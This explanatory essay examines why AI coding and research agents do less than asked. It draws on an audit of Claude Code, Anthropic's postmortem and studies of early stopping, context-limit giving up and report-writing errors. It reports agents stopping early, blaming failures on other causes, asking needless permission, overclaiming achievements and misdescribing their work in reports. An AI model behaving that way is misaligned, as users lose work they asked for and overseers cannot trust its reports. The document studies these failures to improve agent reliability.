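The most detailed record of an agent apparently doing less in everyday use is Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code. Laurenzo posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub, complaining that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude generated the report, which covers 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 passages of reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives a version with the same totals and dates the logs from 30 January to 1 April 2026.

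The report compares how often Claude read files with how often it edited them:

| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to a file not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Reads per edit is an indirect measure, because some edits need less background than others. Editing a file without reading it first is a clearer sign of superficial work. According to benvanik, Claude began inserting new code between a function and the comment describing it, a mistake easy to make without seeing the rest of the file.

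The other main measure came from a *stop hook*, a script that the harness runs automatically when the model ends its turn. This one searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent Claude an instruction to carry on. To avoid an endless loop, it let Claude stop the second time.

The report counts no such "violations" before 8 March and 173 from then until 25 March, or about 10 a day. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* describes them as giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The report's breakdown by type adds up to only 149. In 73 of those, Claude attributed a failure to something other than its own changes, and in 40 it asked whether to continue. Only 22 involved proposing a place to stop or citing the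 session's length, which is closest to premature stopping as defined earlier.

### What the audit can and can't show

The rise from zero is less striking than it looks. The engineer added each phrase to the hook after Claude had used it to avoid work, so the list targeted behaviour that was already a problem. The hook also couldn't record anything before it was installed. A fairer test would search all the logs, including February's, for the finished list of phrases.

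Some of the matched phrases may also have been legitimate. The hook flagged any mention of an "existing bug", for instance, but some bugs do exist before Claude touches the code, and one Hacker News user reported that Claude had correctly identified several. The daily counts add up to 176, not 173, and were uneven, with eight matches on 8 March, none for the next five days and 43 on 18 March.

The logs come from one group with an unusual way of working. Benvanik's version uses a single engineer's data, though Laurenzo said that every senior engineer on the team had noticed similar problems. The engineer's work also changed during the audit, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. New projects may need a different balance of reading and editing, even with the same model.

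The early figures also rest on less data. The report's percentages imply that the first period had about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. For February, the report counts 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt should trigger at least one request, so some February data is probably missing.

The report's estimate of reasoning length needs the most explanation. In early March, Claude Code stopped saving readable reasoning in its logs. Each passage still had a *signature*, a string of characters that, as McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, explains, holds the reasoning in encrypted form. In 7,146 passages that had both a signature and readable text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The report could therefore estimate one from the other, and its figures imply a rule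 of roughly

text length ≈ 0.38 × signature length

By this estimate, the typical passage shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month and about 600 after 12 March.

The correlation is strong, but the readable text was probably not the full reasoning. McCanna notes that Anthropic returns only a summary, so the report may have estimated the length of summaries, and a change in how Anthropic wrote them could have affected the result. The reported direction of change is still believable, because a signature that encrypts less reasoning should be shorter.

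The audit's main conclusion is harder to defend. It linked the decline to the disappearance of readable reasoning, which began on 5 March and was complete by 12 March. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display, not the amount of reasoning. Anthropic also lowered the default effort that same week, so the decline would have seemed to match either change.

The report also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its computers were busy, but the report's averages don't support this well. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was longer during Pacific working hours (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485). The report pointed to particular hours with low figures, but some of the 24 hours will look bad by chance or because of the work done in them.

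### Anthropic's three explanations

Anthropic published its own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. It traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products, not its models. Developers who used the models without Claude Code or the related products were unaffected.

The first was the default effort level. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the decision to lower it "the wrong tradeoff".

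The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a *cache*, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. If a session has been idle for over an hour, the cache is gone and the system has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from such sessions to make them cheaper to resume.

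The deletion should have happened once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest passage of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

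A user could easily run into this problem. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, said he had 11 sessions open that he had left for an hour or more. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Models sometimes lose old reasoning by design. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default didn't receive their reasoning from earlier turns, and developers can still choose that behaviour. The Claude Code bug did more damage partly because it could also delete reasoning in the middle of a task.

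The third change was a line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April because Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. It limited final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no problem. It later ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

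This instruction was in the prompt, but its aim was similar to that of a length penalty in training. A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the model left work out or did it worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats a user's workaround as further proof that the instruction did harm. The user said the limits were still in effect after their official removal and wrote a script to counteract them, which improved the output. But the script targeted five failure modes, including not rereading the source material, so the improvement can't be attributed only to counteracting the word limits.

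Some users also doubted Anthropic's stated reasons. One user quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money and called latency an excuse. Anthropic mentioned both speed and the cost to users in its account, and told Fortune that computing power is scarce across the industry. Whatever its motive, Anthropic pays for the computation and was also choosing how much of it users got by default.

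### Matching the dates

The postmortem addresses complaints from many users over about six weeks. It explains Laurenzo's audit, which ended on 1 April, less well. The table adds a fourth change, adaptive reasoning, which Cherny mentioned but the postmortem doesn't list as a cause.

| Change | In effect | Overlap with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reasoning on by default | From 9 February | 9 February–1 April |
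| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March–7 April | 4 March–1 April |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | 26 March–1 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | None |

The length instruction came two weeks after the last log in the audit, so Laurenzo's figures aren't evidence that asking a model for concise replies makes it do less work.

The bug began the day after the last recorded stop-hook violation and overlaps with only the last seven days. It may have contributed to one late change, an increase in how often the engineer interrupted Claude. The rate rose from 5.9 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls between 8 and 23 March to 11.4 after that, but it had already been rising for weeks.

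The effort change fits the March figures best. It took effect four days before the first violation and lasted until after the logs ended. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude also makes fewer tool calls at lower effort, which is consistent with less reading. One Hacker News user learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and reported no more terrible sessions after setting effort to max.

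Still, only the timing matches. The report doesn't include the engineer's effort level, and anyone who had already chosen high effort would have kept it. Others on Hacker News complained that Claude had begun rushing to finish even at high effort. The best test would have been whether Claude went back to reading more after Anthropic reversed the change, but the logs end before then.

The largest change in the audit came before Anthropic changed the default effort. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0 overall, and about four-fifths of that fall had happened by the middle period. In the last two full weeks of February, before the default changed, the weekly figures were 2.8 and 3.2. Estimated reasoning had also fallen by two-thirds by then.

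None of the postmortem's three changes can explain this. One possible cause is adaptive reasoning, which became the default on 9 February. Cherny agreed in his reply that it would have affected how much Claude reasoned. But it arrived together with a new model, Opus 4.6, which may have behaved differently. The engineer's work may also have changed, and some of February's logs appear to be missing, so we can't tell from the audit which of these differences mattered. InfoQ concludes that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates support that for only one of them, and only for part of the decline.

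### How a setting came to look like a character

Many users thought Claude's character had changed. A Reddit post that PC Gamer quotes called the model lazy, ignorant and myopic. One Hacker News user suspected that Claude had "avoidant tendencies" and that training had pushed it to finish and move on, and linked this to Anthropic's research on emotion concepts. The engineer in the audit used the word "lazy" almost twice as often in prompts after 8 March, though still only 0.13 times per 1,000 words.

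Users had little evidence of what had changed. Claude Code no longer displayed its reasoning by default, a notice about effort levels is easy to dismiss, and the three changes affected different people at different times. At first, even Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

But at least part of the change came from lowering the effort setting to medium, which didn't alter the trained model and which users could reverse with one command. Avoidant tendencies might still explain some of what that user saw, since the complaints at high effort remain unexplained. To test that theory, the user would have to run the same tasks on the same model, with the same effort level and harness.

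Claude's own account in the audit was no more reliable. The report ends with a note in which Claude asks Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think", after admitting that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Its evidence that it had lost this ability was the same logs the engineer had.

The same confusion could easily arise again. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Opus 5 and earlier Opus models default to high, so a developer who switches to the newer model without setting a level moves down one level. Medium effort on a better model may still produce better work, and Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again on each new model. If the work becomes less thorough, the effort level is the first thing to check.

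## Why thoroughness falls in long and multi-part tasks

Even at a fixed effort level, a long task gives an agent more chances to leave something out. To review 80 files, it has to read the request, plan the work, repeat one step 80 times, track its progress, decide when to stop, and write a report. It can miss part of the task at any of these stages.

### Slips and stopping

Suppose that an agent reviews each of the 80 files properly with probability 0.98, and that a slip on one file doesn't affect the others. The probability that it reviews all 80 properly is

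0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20

Four runs in five therefore contain at least one slip. But the agent still reviews 80 × 0.98 = 78.4 files properly on average, and it falls below 75 in fewer than one run in 100. Slips at this rate can't explain a run that covers 11 files. The slip rate would have to be 86% to bring the average down to 11, which seems implausible for a step as simple as opening a file.

Now suppose that the agent never slips, but that before each file there is a 2% chance that it ends the review. The probability of finishing all 80 is again about 20%, but the average number of files reviewed is

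0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 39

Two agents might each work through 80 files with a 2% chance of failing at each one. When a failure occurs, one agent skips the file and continues, while the other ends the run. About 22% of the second agent's runs (1 − 0.98¹²) cover 11 files or fewer, so the same small risk does much more damage when it ends the run than when it affects only one file. A test that records only whether an agent finished all 80 files would give both agents the same average score.

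Slips and early stopping leave different patterns in the log. Slips leave gaps scattered through the list, while stopping leaves everything after a certain point untouched. An agent can also cover only 11 files because it planned to read just a sample. Nolan doesn't say which files Claude Code opened, so it could have stopped early or planned to read only a sample, but ordinary slips are an unlikely cause.

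Real slips may also come in clusters, as in the earlier example of the hurried writer, so some runs could go much worse than the first calculation suggests.

### Reading the request

A model can skip part of a request even when the task needs no files or tools. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three prompts, which asked for an explanation of several topics in quantum physics, at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a 1,000-word essay. They published results for five of the six combinations of model and prompt, and the ordinary reply fell short in all five.

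Besides producing the short list and short essay described earlier, GPT-4o left out two of the five physics topics. DeepSeek's model wrote 130 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. When also told to be thorough, it wrote 712 words, and its physics answer grew from 152 words to 414.

The missing parts tended to come from the end, so the models seem to have stopped early rather than skipped parts at random. GPT-4o's list stopped after the fifth challenge, and both models explained superposition and the double-slit experiment but ended before reaching Bell's inequalities.

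Five results from two models show that such omissions happen, but not how often. The automatic coverage scores are also doubtful, because they were based on expected keywords, and a reply can mention a keyword without covering the topic. GPT-4o's list scored 0.90 with three of the eight challenges missing, and the physics answer scored 0.70 with two of five topics missing, so the counts of words and sections are better evidence.

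The number of instructions may matter as well as their length. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions only about 15% of the time. They suggest that the instructions interfere with each other, because a model that followed each one 90% of the time would follow all ten 35% of the time. But even without interference, a model that followed each one 83% of the time would follow all ten about 15% of the time.

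### Turning the request into a plan

An agent on a long task often writes a plan or notes and works from those instead of the original request, which can cause it to lose details. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this problem in the company's coding agent, Devin. Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries to files unprompted, but it sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, Devin's performance fell.

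An agent might shorten "go through each of the 80 files" to "review the files" in its notes. It could then read 11 files, compare its work with the notes and find nothing missing.

### Repeating the same step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how well models carry out a long series of simple steps. They began with a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can do with probability s of making no mistake is

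H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of a perfect run (s = 0.5), H is about 34 steps when p = 0.98 and about 69 when p = 0.99. For H to reach 80 steps, p must be just over 0.991. Raising p by one percentage point, which would look trivial on a short test, can therefore double the length of task that a model completes without error.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt included the plan and all the necessary facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

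All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Even when all of them were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Length had almost no effect on the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, but errors in the transcript still made them less accurate.

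The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model's own earlier errors make further errors more likely. It resembles the persona mixture example. It also shows how a model can seem to tire without any lasting internal state, since the same model at the same turn did better or worse depending only on what the transcript contained.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they saw. The models also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a smaller problem for current agents, which usually reason, although they may still be vulnerable on turns when they don't.

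Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in a single reply. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even large models failed beyond about six steps. So by 2025, several models could repeat a simple step more than 80 times, but adding numbers is much easier than reviewing files. The experiment also counted wrong sums, not skipped work, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has taken shortcuts is more likely to take others.

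### Keeping track

Another common explanation is that the model forgets what the user asked for. Ma and Liu tested this with a long, deliberately confusing conversation. They gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start. Then, on every turn, they sent 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text and asked for a short summary or an answer that depended on the facts.

Neither model lost any of the 12 facts, which surprised the researchers. DeepSeek's model kept them for 200 turns, and GPT-4o kept them for 142 before the researchers ran out of time. When a message changed the project's name from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

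The test was easier than it sounds, because the model could copy the facts from its previous summary and only had to ignore the new text. An agent reviewing files has to use what it reads. Ma and Liu cite a study by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs lowered accuracy by 14% to 85%, even when the model could retrieve all the information it needed.

Still, agents seem to lose sight of the goal fairly rarely on real tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies the failures of eight models on 100 research tasks each. It records "goal drift" in 62 of the 800 runs, or about 8%.

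Agents lose track of details more often in long tasks. When the context window fills up, many harnesses replace the older part of the history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data analysis agents, found that some repeated actions to recover information lost when their context was rewritten, while others mostly did so to check results that were still in their context. With GPT-5.5, 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps contained such repetition, compared with 70% on tasks of eleven steps or more.

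In runs with very long histories, compaction halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. That drop is too small to explain most of the unopened files in an 80-file review.

### Deciding to stop

In many harnesses, a run ends when the model's output indicates that it is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks, which developers use to build harnesses, determine whether a run should continue. OpenAI's Agents SDK treats a reply as final if it has the right format and contains no tool calls. Some others give the model a tool for declaring the task complete. Many also limit the number of turns, but a run can reach the limit whether or not the work is done.

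OpenAI's rule makes it easy for a model to stop by accident. If the model writes "I've reviewed the first 11 files and will continue with the rest" without also making a tool call, the harness may treat this message as the final answer. The user would see the model stop early even though it had said it would continue.

More often, the model wrongly judges that the task is complete. *SHIELDA* (2025), which classifies agent errors, attributes early stopping to partial signs of success and shallow checks. An agent that finds no problems in its first 11 files could conclude that the whole collection is sound.

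*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested how agents decide to stop by starting them partway through tasks, with some necessary work missing but recoverable. Under an ordinary controller, 40 of 66 runs (61%) ended without the evidence needed to support stopping. No runs ended that way when the controller required the evidence. The tasks were chosen for the test, so 61% isn't a rate for ordinary work, but the result shows that agents often stop when they could continue.

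Language models can also stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) followed coding agents from their first edit to the end of the run. Among runs that reached a correct solution, the first edit already passed the benchmark's tests in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but the agents kept working. Some of this extra work may have been sensible checking, since an agent doesn't know in advance that its code will pass.

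The two results are compatible if agents are bad at recognising when a task is complete. The type of task may also affect whether they stop too late or too early. A coding agent can keep running tests after it has fixed a bug, whereas an agent reviewing files gets no signal that it has skipped one.

### Hurrying near the context limit

Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of space left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its figures were very precise but wrong.

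In its most informative test, Cognition enabled a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model stopped taking shortcuts. Its usable space had not increased, so it must have been responding to how much space it appeared to have. Cognition gave no figures for how often the model took shortcuts before or after the change.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured something similar with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used at most 12 discs, which need 4,095 moves, so that the full solution would fit within the models' limits. This avoids one of Lawsen's objections to Apple's study. A panel of language models then separated the failures where a model gave up, saying it lacked the capacity, from those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

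Giving up accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% by DeepSeek-R1, but only 20% by OpenAI's o4 Mini and 5% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figure was 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's account. This is consistent with that account, because the panel looked for explicit statements about lack of capacity. If a model hurried without saying so, the study would have counted its wrong answer as a lack of ability.

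Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model how many tokens it thought it had needed, and calculated

T = estimated tokens / tokens actually used

When models had expressed concern about running out of room, they overestimated how much room the task would take by about 24%. Otherwise, they underestimated it by 19%. The researchers conclude that models give up partly because they overestimate how much a task will take. But they asked for the estimate after the model had finished. A model that had just called the task too long may have given a high number to match, so it is uncertain whether overestimating caused models to give up.

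Later models behave differently near the context limit. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four of them a tool for compacting their history and a warning when space was running low. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and carried on.

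This differs from what Cognition saw, because the limit was real and the warning was explicit. But Opus 5.5 could have made room and continued, and finishing early may have hurt its results. At small limits, it scored lower on questions about US government finances than when the harness compacted its history automatically. GPT-6.1 Sol, which used the tool much more often, raised its score from 21% to 56% at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Other differences between the models could have contributed to the gap.

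Models can also compact too early. The researchers had told them to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without this instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi typically first compacted when the context was 29% full, and Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. Devoto and colleagues suggest that length penalties in training may have taught Kimi to save tokens even when it has plenty of room.

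With larger limits, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss. The benchmarks contained only 90 questions and 22 programming competitions, so chance could account for some of these differences. But the results suggest that compacting early, unlike answering early, doesn't always reduce quality.

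### Writing the report

By the end of a long task, an agent has to describe work that may be thousands of lines back in its log or missing from its context. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses 540 judgments of scientific papers written by AI agents. Checks of whether a paper matched its code failed 52% of the time, and checks on claims about what the agent had run failed 26%. Outright misconduct was much rarer, with checks for results written directly into the code failing 1% of the time.

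The papers typically described something close to what the agent had done, but not exactly the same, possibly because the agent wrote from its plan or a summary without going back to the log. For example, if it ran fewer training rounds than planned, the paper would give the wrong number if the agent relied on the plan.

An agent can avoid such errors even on long tasks. None of the papers by the agent listed as "astra-6" failed the check against the code, while the failure rate was 28% for "opus-5.5" and 56% to 84% for six of the other agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* records gaps between the report and the log in about 60% of runs, and overclaiming in 78%. Overclaiming was about ten times as common as goal drift, so agents must often have stayed on the right task but exaggerated what they had achieved.

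### Unfinished work or poor judgement?

An agent that does badly on a long piece of real work may have skipped parts of it, or may have done all of it poorly. Tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, include examples of poor but complete work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

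In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This was mainly poor judgement, since Astra did run the experiment and analyse the results. It may also have skipped a check, because reading a few failed runs would probably have revealed the problem.

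In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an employee made a simple one. The model included too much information, so it failed through a lack of skill or taste rather than superficial engagement. The models also suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

These are selected examples, so some of the unmet requirements could still have been omissions. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

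*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a longer test, in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, though knowing that AI had written them may have affected their verdict. The agents finished days of engineering, so they didn't fail for lack of activity, and the study lists poor judgement among the main causes.

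Success rates alone don't show which of these causes led to a failure. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work to be at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of real freelance projects. The other 84.2% could include both unfinished projects and finished ones of poor quality.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests that superficial engagement is also common in research. It reports that agents reviewed their own work only superficially in 40% of runs, and that in 83% they left problems uncorrected that they had apparently recognised. Some of those problems may have been too hard to fix, but lack of skill wouldn't explain why the agents left the rest.

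## Prompts, task structure and checks that produce fuller work

The wording of a request is the easiest thing for a user to change. Tests on newer models give little support to the common advice to motivate a model like a reluctant employee, with encouragement, offers of money or warnings. There are better reasons to spell out what the finished work must contain, and the strongest evidence is for checks that the agent can't skip.

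### Early advice about wording

*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) popularized emotional appeals. The researchers added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts and reported better and more truthful answers. The best sentence beat the worst by about 6% on one benchmark, and a different sentence did best on another.

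"Take a deep breath" comes from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). The researchers had a language model propose instructions for school maths problems, scored each instruction, and showed the model the scores so that it could propose better instructions. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2% in round 107, but "Let's do the math!" had already scored 78.2% in round 6, so the words about breathing may have added nothing. Both scores come from the same problems that the researchers used to pick the phrases, which tends to inflate the scores of the phrases they picked.

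The idea of offering a model a tip came from a social media post. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early experiment in which prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 included either an offer of $1 to $1,000 or the sentence "I won't tip by the way". Like the other two studies, it measured the quality of answers to short tasks, not whether a model finished a long one.

In 2023, the developer of Aider, an open-source coding tool, tested for laziness directly. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which the model had to move a piece of code within a large file. The moved code had to be about as long as the original, so the model would fail if it replaced the code with a comment such as "include original method body".

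GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with Aider's usual edit format and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. The developer then switched to "unified diffs", a standard format that marks each line as added, removed or unchanged. The pass rate rose to 61%, and placeholders appeared in only four tasks. Adding to the prompt that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code lowered the score with both formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent had much less effect than the new format.

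Aider's developer suggests that diffs encourage rigour because programs usually read them. This fits the imitation account, since a person can fill in a placeholder but a program can't. But the model passed about 36 more tasks, while placeholders disappeared from only eight, so most of the improvement probably came from fewer edits failing for other reasons.

The problem also came back with new models. OpenAI said it intended its next GPT-4 Turbo to reduce laziness, but Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports worse scores with the new format. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found the April version more prone to lazy coding than the earlier Turbo models.

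### Threats, tips and tone on newer models

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised $0.50 per correct answer, some said there would be no payment, and some told the model that it was a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% in every condition, with 3,680 attempts in each.

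The promise of money clearly didn't make the answers more accurate. Belotti and colleagues' explanation is that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That can't be right for the reasoning models in their sample, which can write more or fewer tokens before they answer.

Wharton's *Research and Insights*, which summarises reports from the business school's AI lab, gives a similar result for harder questions. Neither threats nor tips significantly improved performance overall. The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions, but the researchers couldn't predict which ones would benefit. Someone who tries a threat once and gets a better answer may have happened to ask one of those questions.

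Discouragement has a more consistent effect. In the tests by Nahum and colleagues, models produced shorter and worse work when told that a task was meaningless or probably too hard for them. Threatening them with a financial loss made their replies longer, and in all but one model it raised effort and performance more than offering a reward did. However, the researchers used a model to judge effort, and such judges may rate longer replies more highly.

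Politeness has had less effect on accuracy in larger tests. In Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025), GPT-4o answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions. Rudeness significantly reduced accuracy on some humanities subjects, but the effect mostly disappeared across all subjects combined. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that the effects of politeness differed between models and between English, Hindi and Spanish.

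*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), a larger follow-up to *Mind Your Tone* by the same researchers, tested four models on 570 questions in seven tones, from flattery to threats. GPT-4o no longer did better with rude prompts, scoring 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.2% with very rude ones. No model's accuracy varied by more than three points across the tones.

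Answer length varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one. But the neutral opening included an instruction to give "the single letter" of the correct option, while the polite one included an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully". Those instructions, rather than the courtesy, may have caused the difference.

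Emotion in the user's message matters little too. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, and stronger wording ("I am extremely angry") added little. A program that picked an emotion for each question produced more reliable gains, but it was trained on scored answers to many similar questions, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

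All these tests used short questions, so they can't rule out an effect on how many files an agent opens. *Under Pressure* (2026) is more relevant because it looked for shortcuts, though in a very small model. A prompt designed to apply pressure led to signs of shortcut-taking in 11 of 20 runs, compared with three for urgency and two for threats. The study suggests that the pressure prompt had this effect because it explicitly allowed the model to aim for visible success, which would mean that the permission mattered more than the emotional tone.

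### Assigned roles

Many prompts begin by telling the model it is an expert. The Wharton lab found that this didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that telling a model it was a layperson or a small child often lowered accuracy.

Assigning a model a role has mixed effects on longer work. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and ran each request with and without the role. Among other things, a model judged whether the replies were complete, usable pieces of work rather than outlines or placeholders. With the role, scores on this measure rose by 4 to 16 percentage points in seven of the eight models tested and fell by 5 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

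But the role lowered all eight models' scores by 17 to 30 points on following explicit instructions about things like word count, format and required keywords. Under the mixture account, this may be because a role brings in the habits of the people who hold it. One prompt banned commas, which a cardiologist writing a guideline wouldn't normally avoid. For the 80-file review, calling the model a meticulous auditor might produce a report that looks fuller but skips some files, despite the instruction to cover them all.

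### Why specific instructions do more

The instruction "be thorough" does not specify what counts as thorough. An explicit request for detail can still help, and it lengthened most of the answers in Ma and Liu's small test. But an instruction to open 80 named files also gives the agent a list to check its work against, and a user or program can use the same list to find what is missing.

The request should name every item, or point to a list that does. A model could read only a sample of the files and still comply with "Review the files", but not with a request that lists all 80 by name. The request should also say how thorough the review must be, such as reading each file from beginning to end and recording every problem with its line number.

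Explaining the purpose of a task helps the agent handle cases the instructions don't mention. If the user explains that the company is about to move its customer records to a new database, the agent has a reason to look closely at a dull date-conversion file that would otherwise look unimportant.

The prompt should also tell the model that it can report that the work is incomplete. This advice follows from the training incentives described earlier, not from a direct test of such an instruction. Telling the model that a partial report is useful at least removes one cue that it must claim success.

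Blanket rules about brevity are risky because they don't specify what to shorten. Claude Code's short-lived word limits are one example. In Kumar and Dobariya's test, the rude prompt forbade "any extra text". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its shortest and least accurate answers to that prompt, with 87.7% accuracy compared with 90.1% for the neutral prompt. GPT-4o's shortest answers were its most accurate, so the effect depends on the model. It is safer to limit the length of the final message, but not the length of the work.

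### Defining "done"

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 published research projects to install on a new computer. A hidden test then ran part of each project's experiment. The five models failed 181 times, and in 102 of those cases the agent had decided by itself to stop. Before stopping, agents often ran their own check, but it tested something easier than the task required or something different. For example, an agent might confirm that a program loads but not run the experiment.

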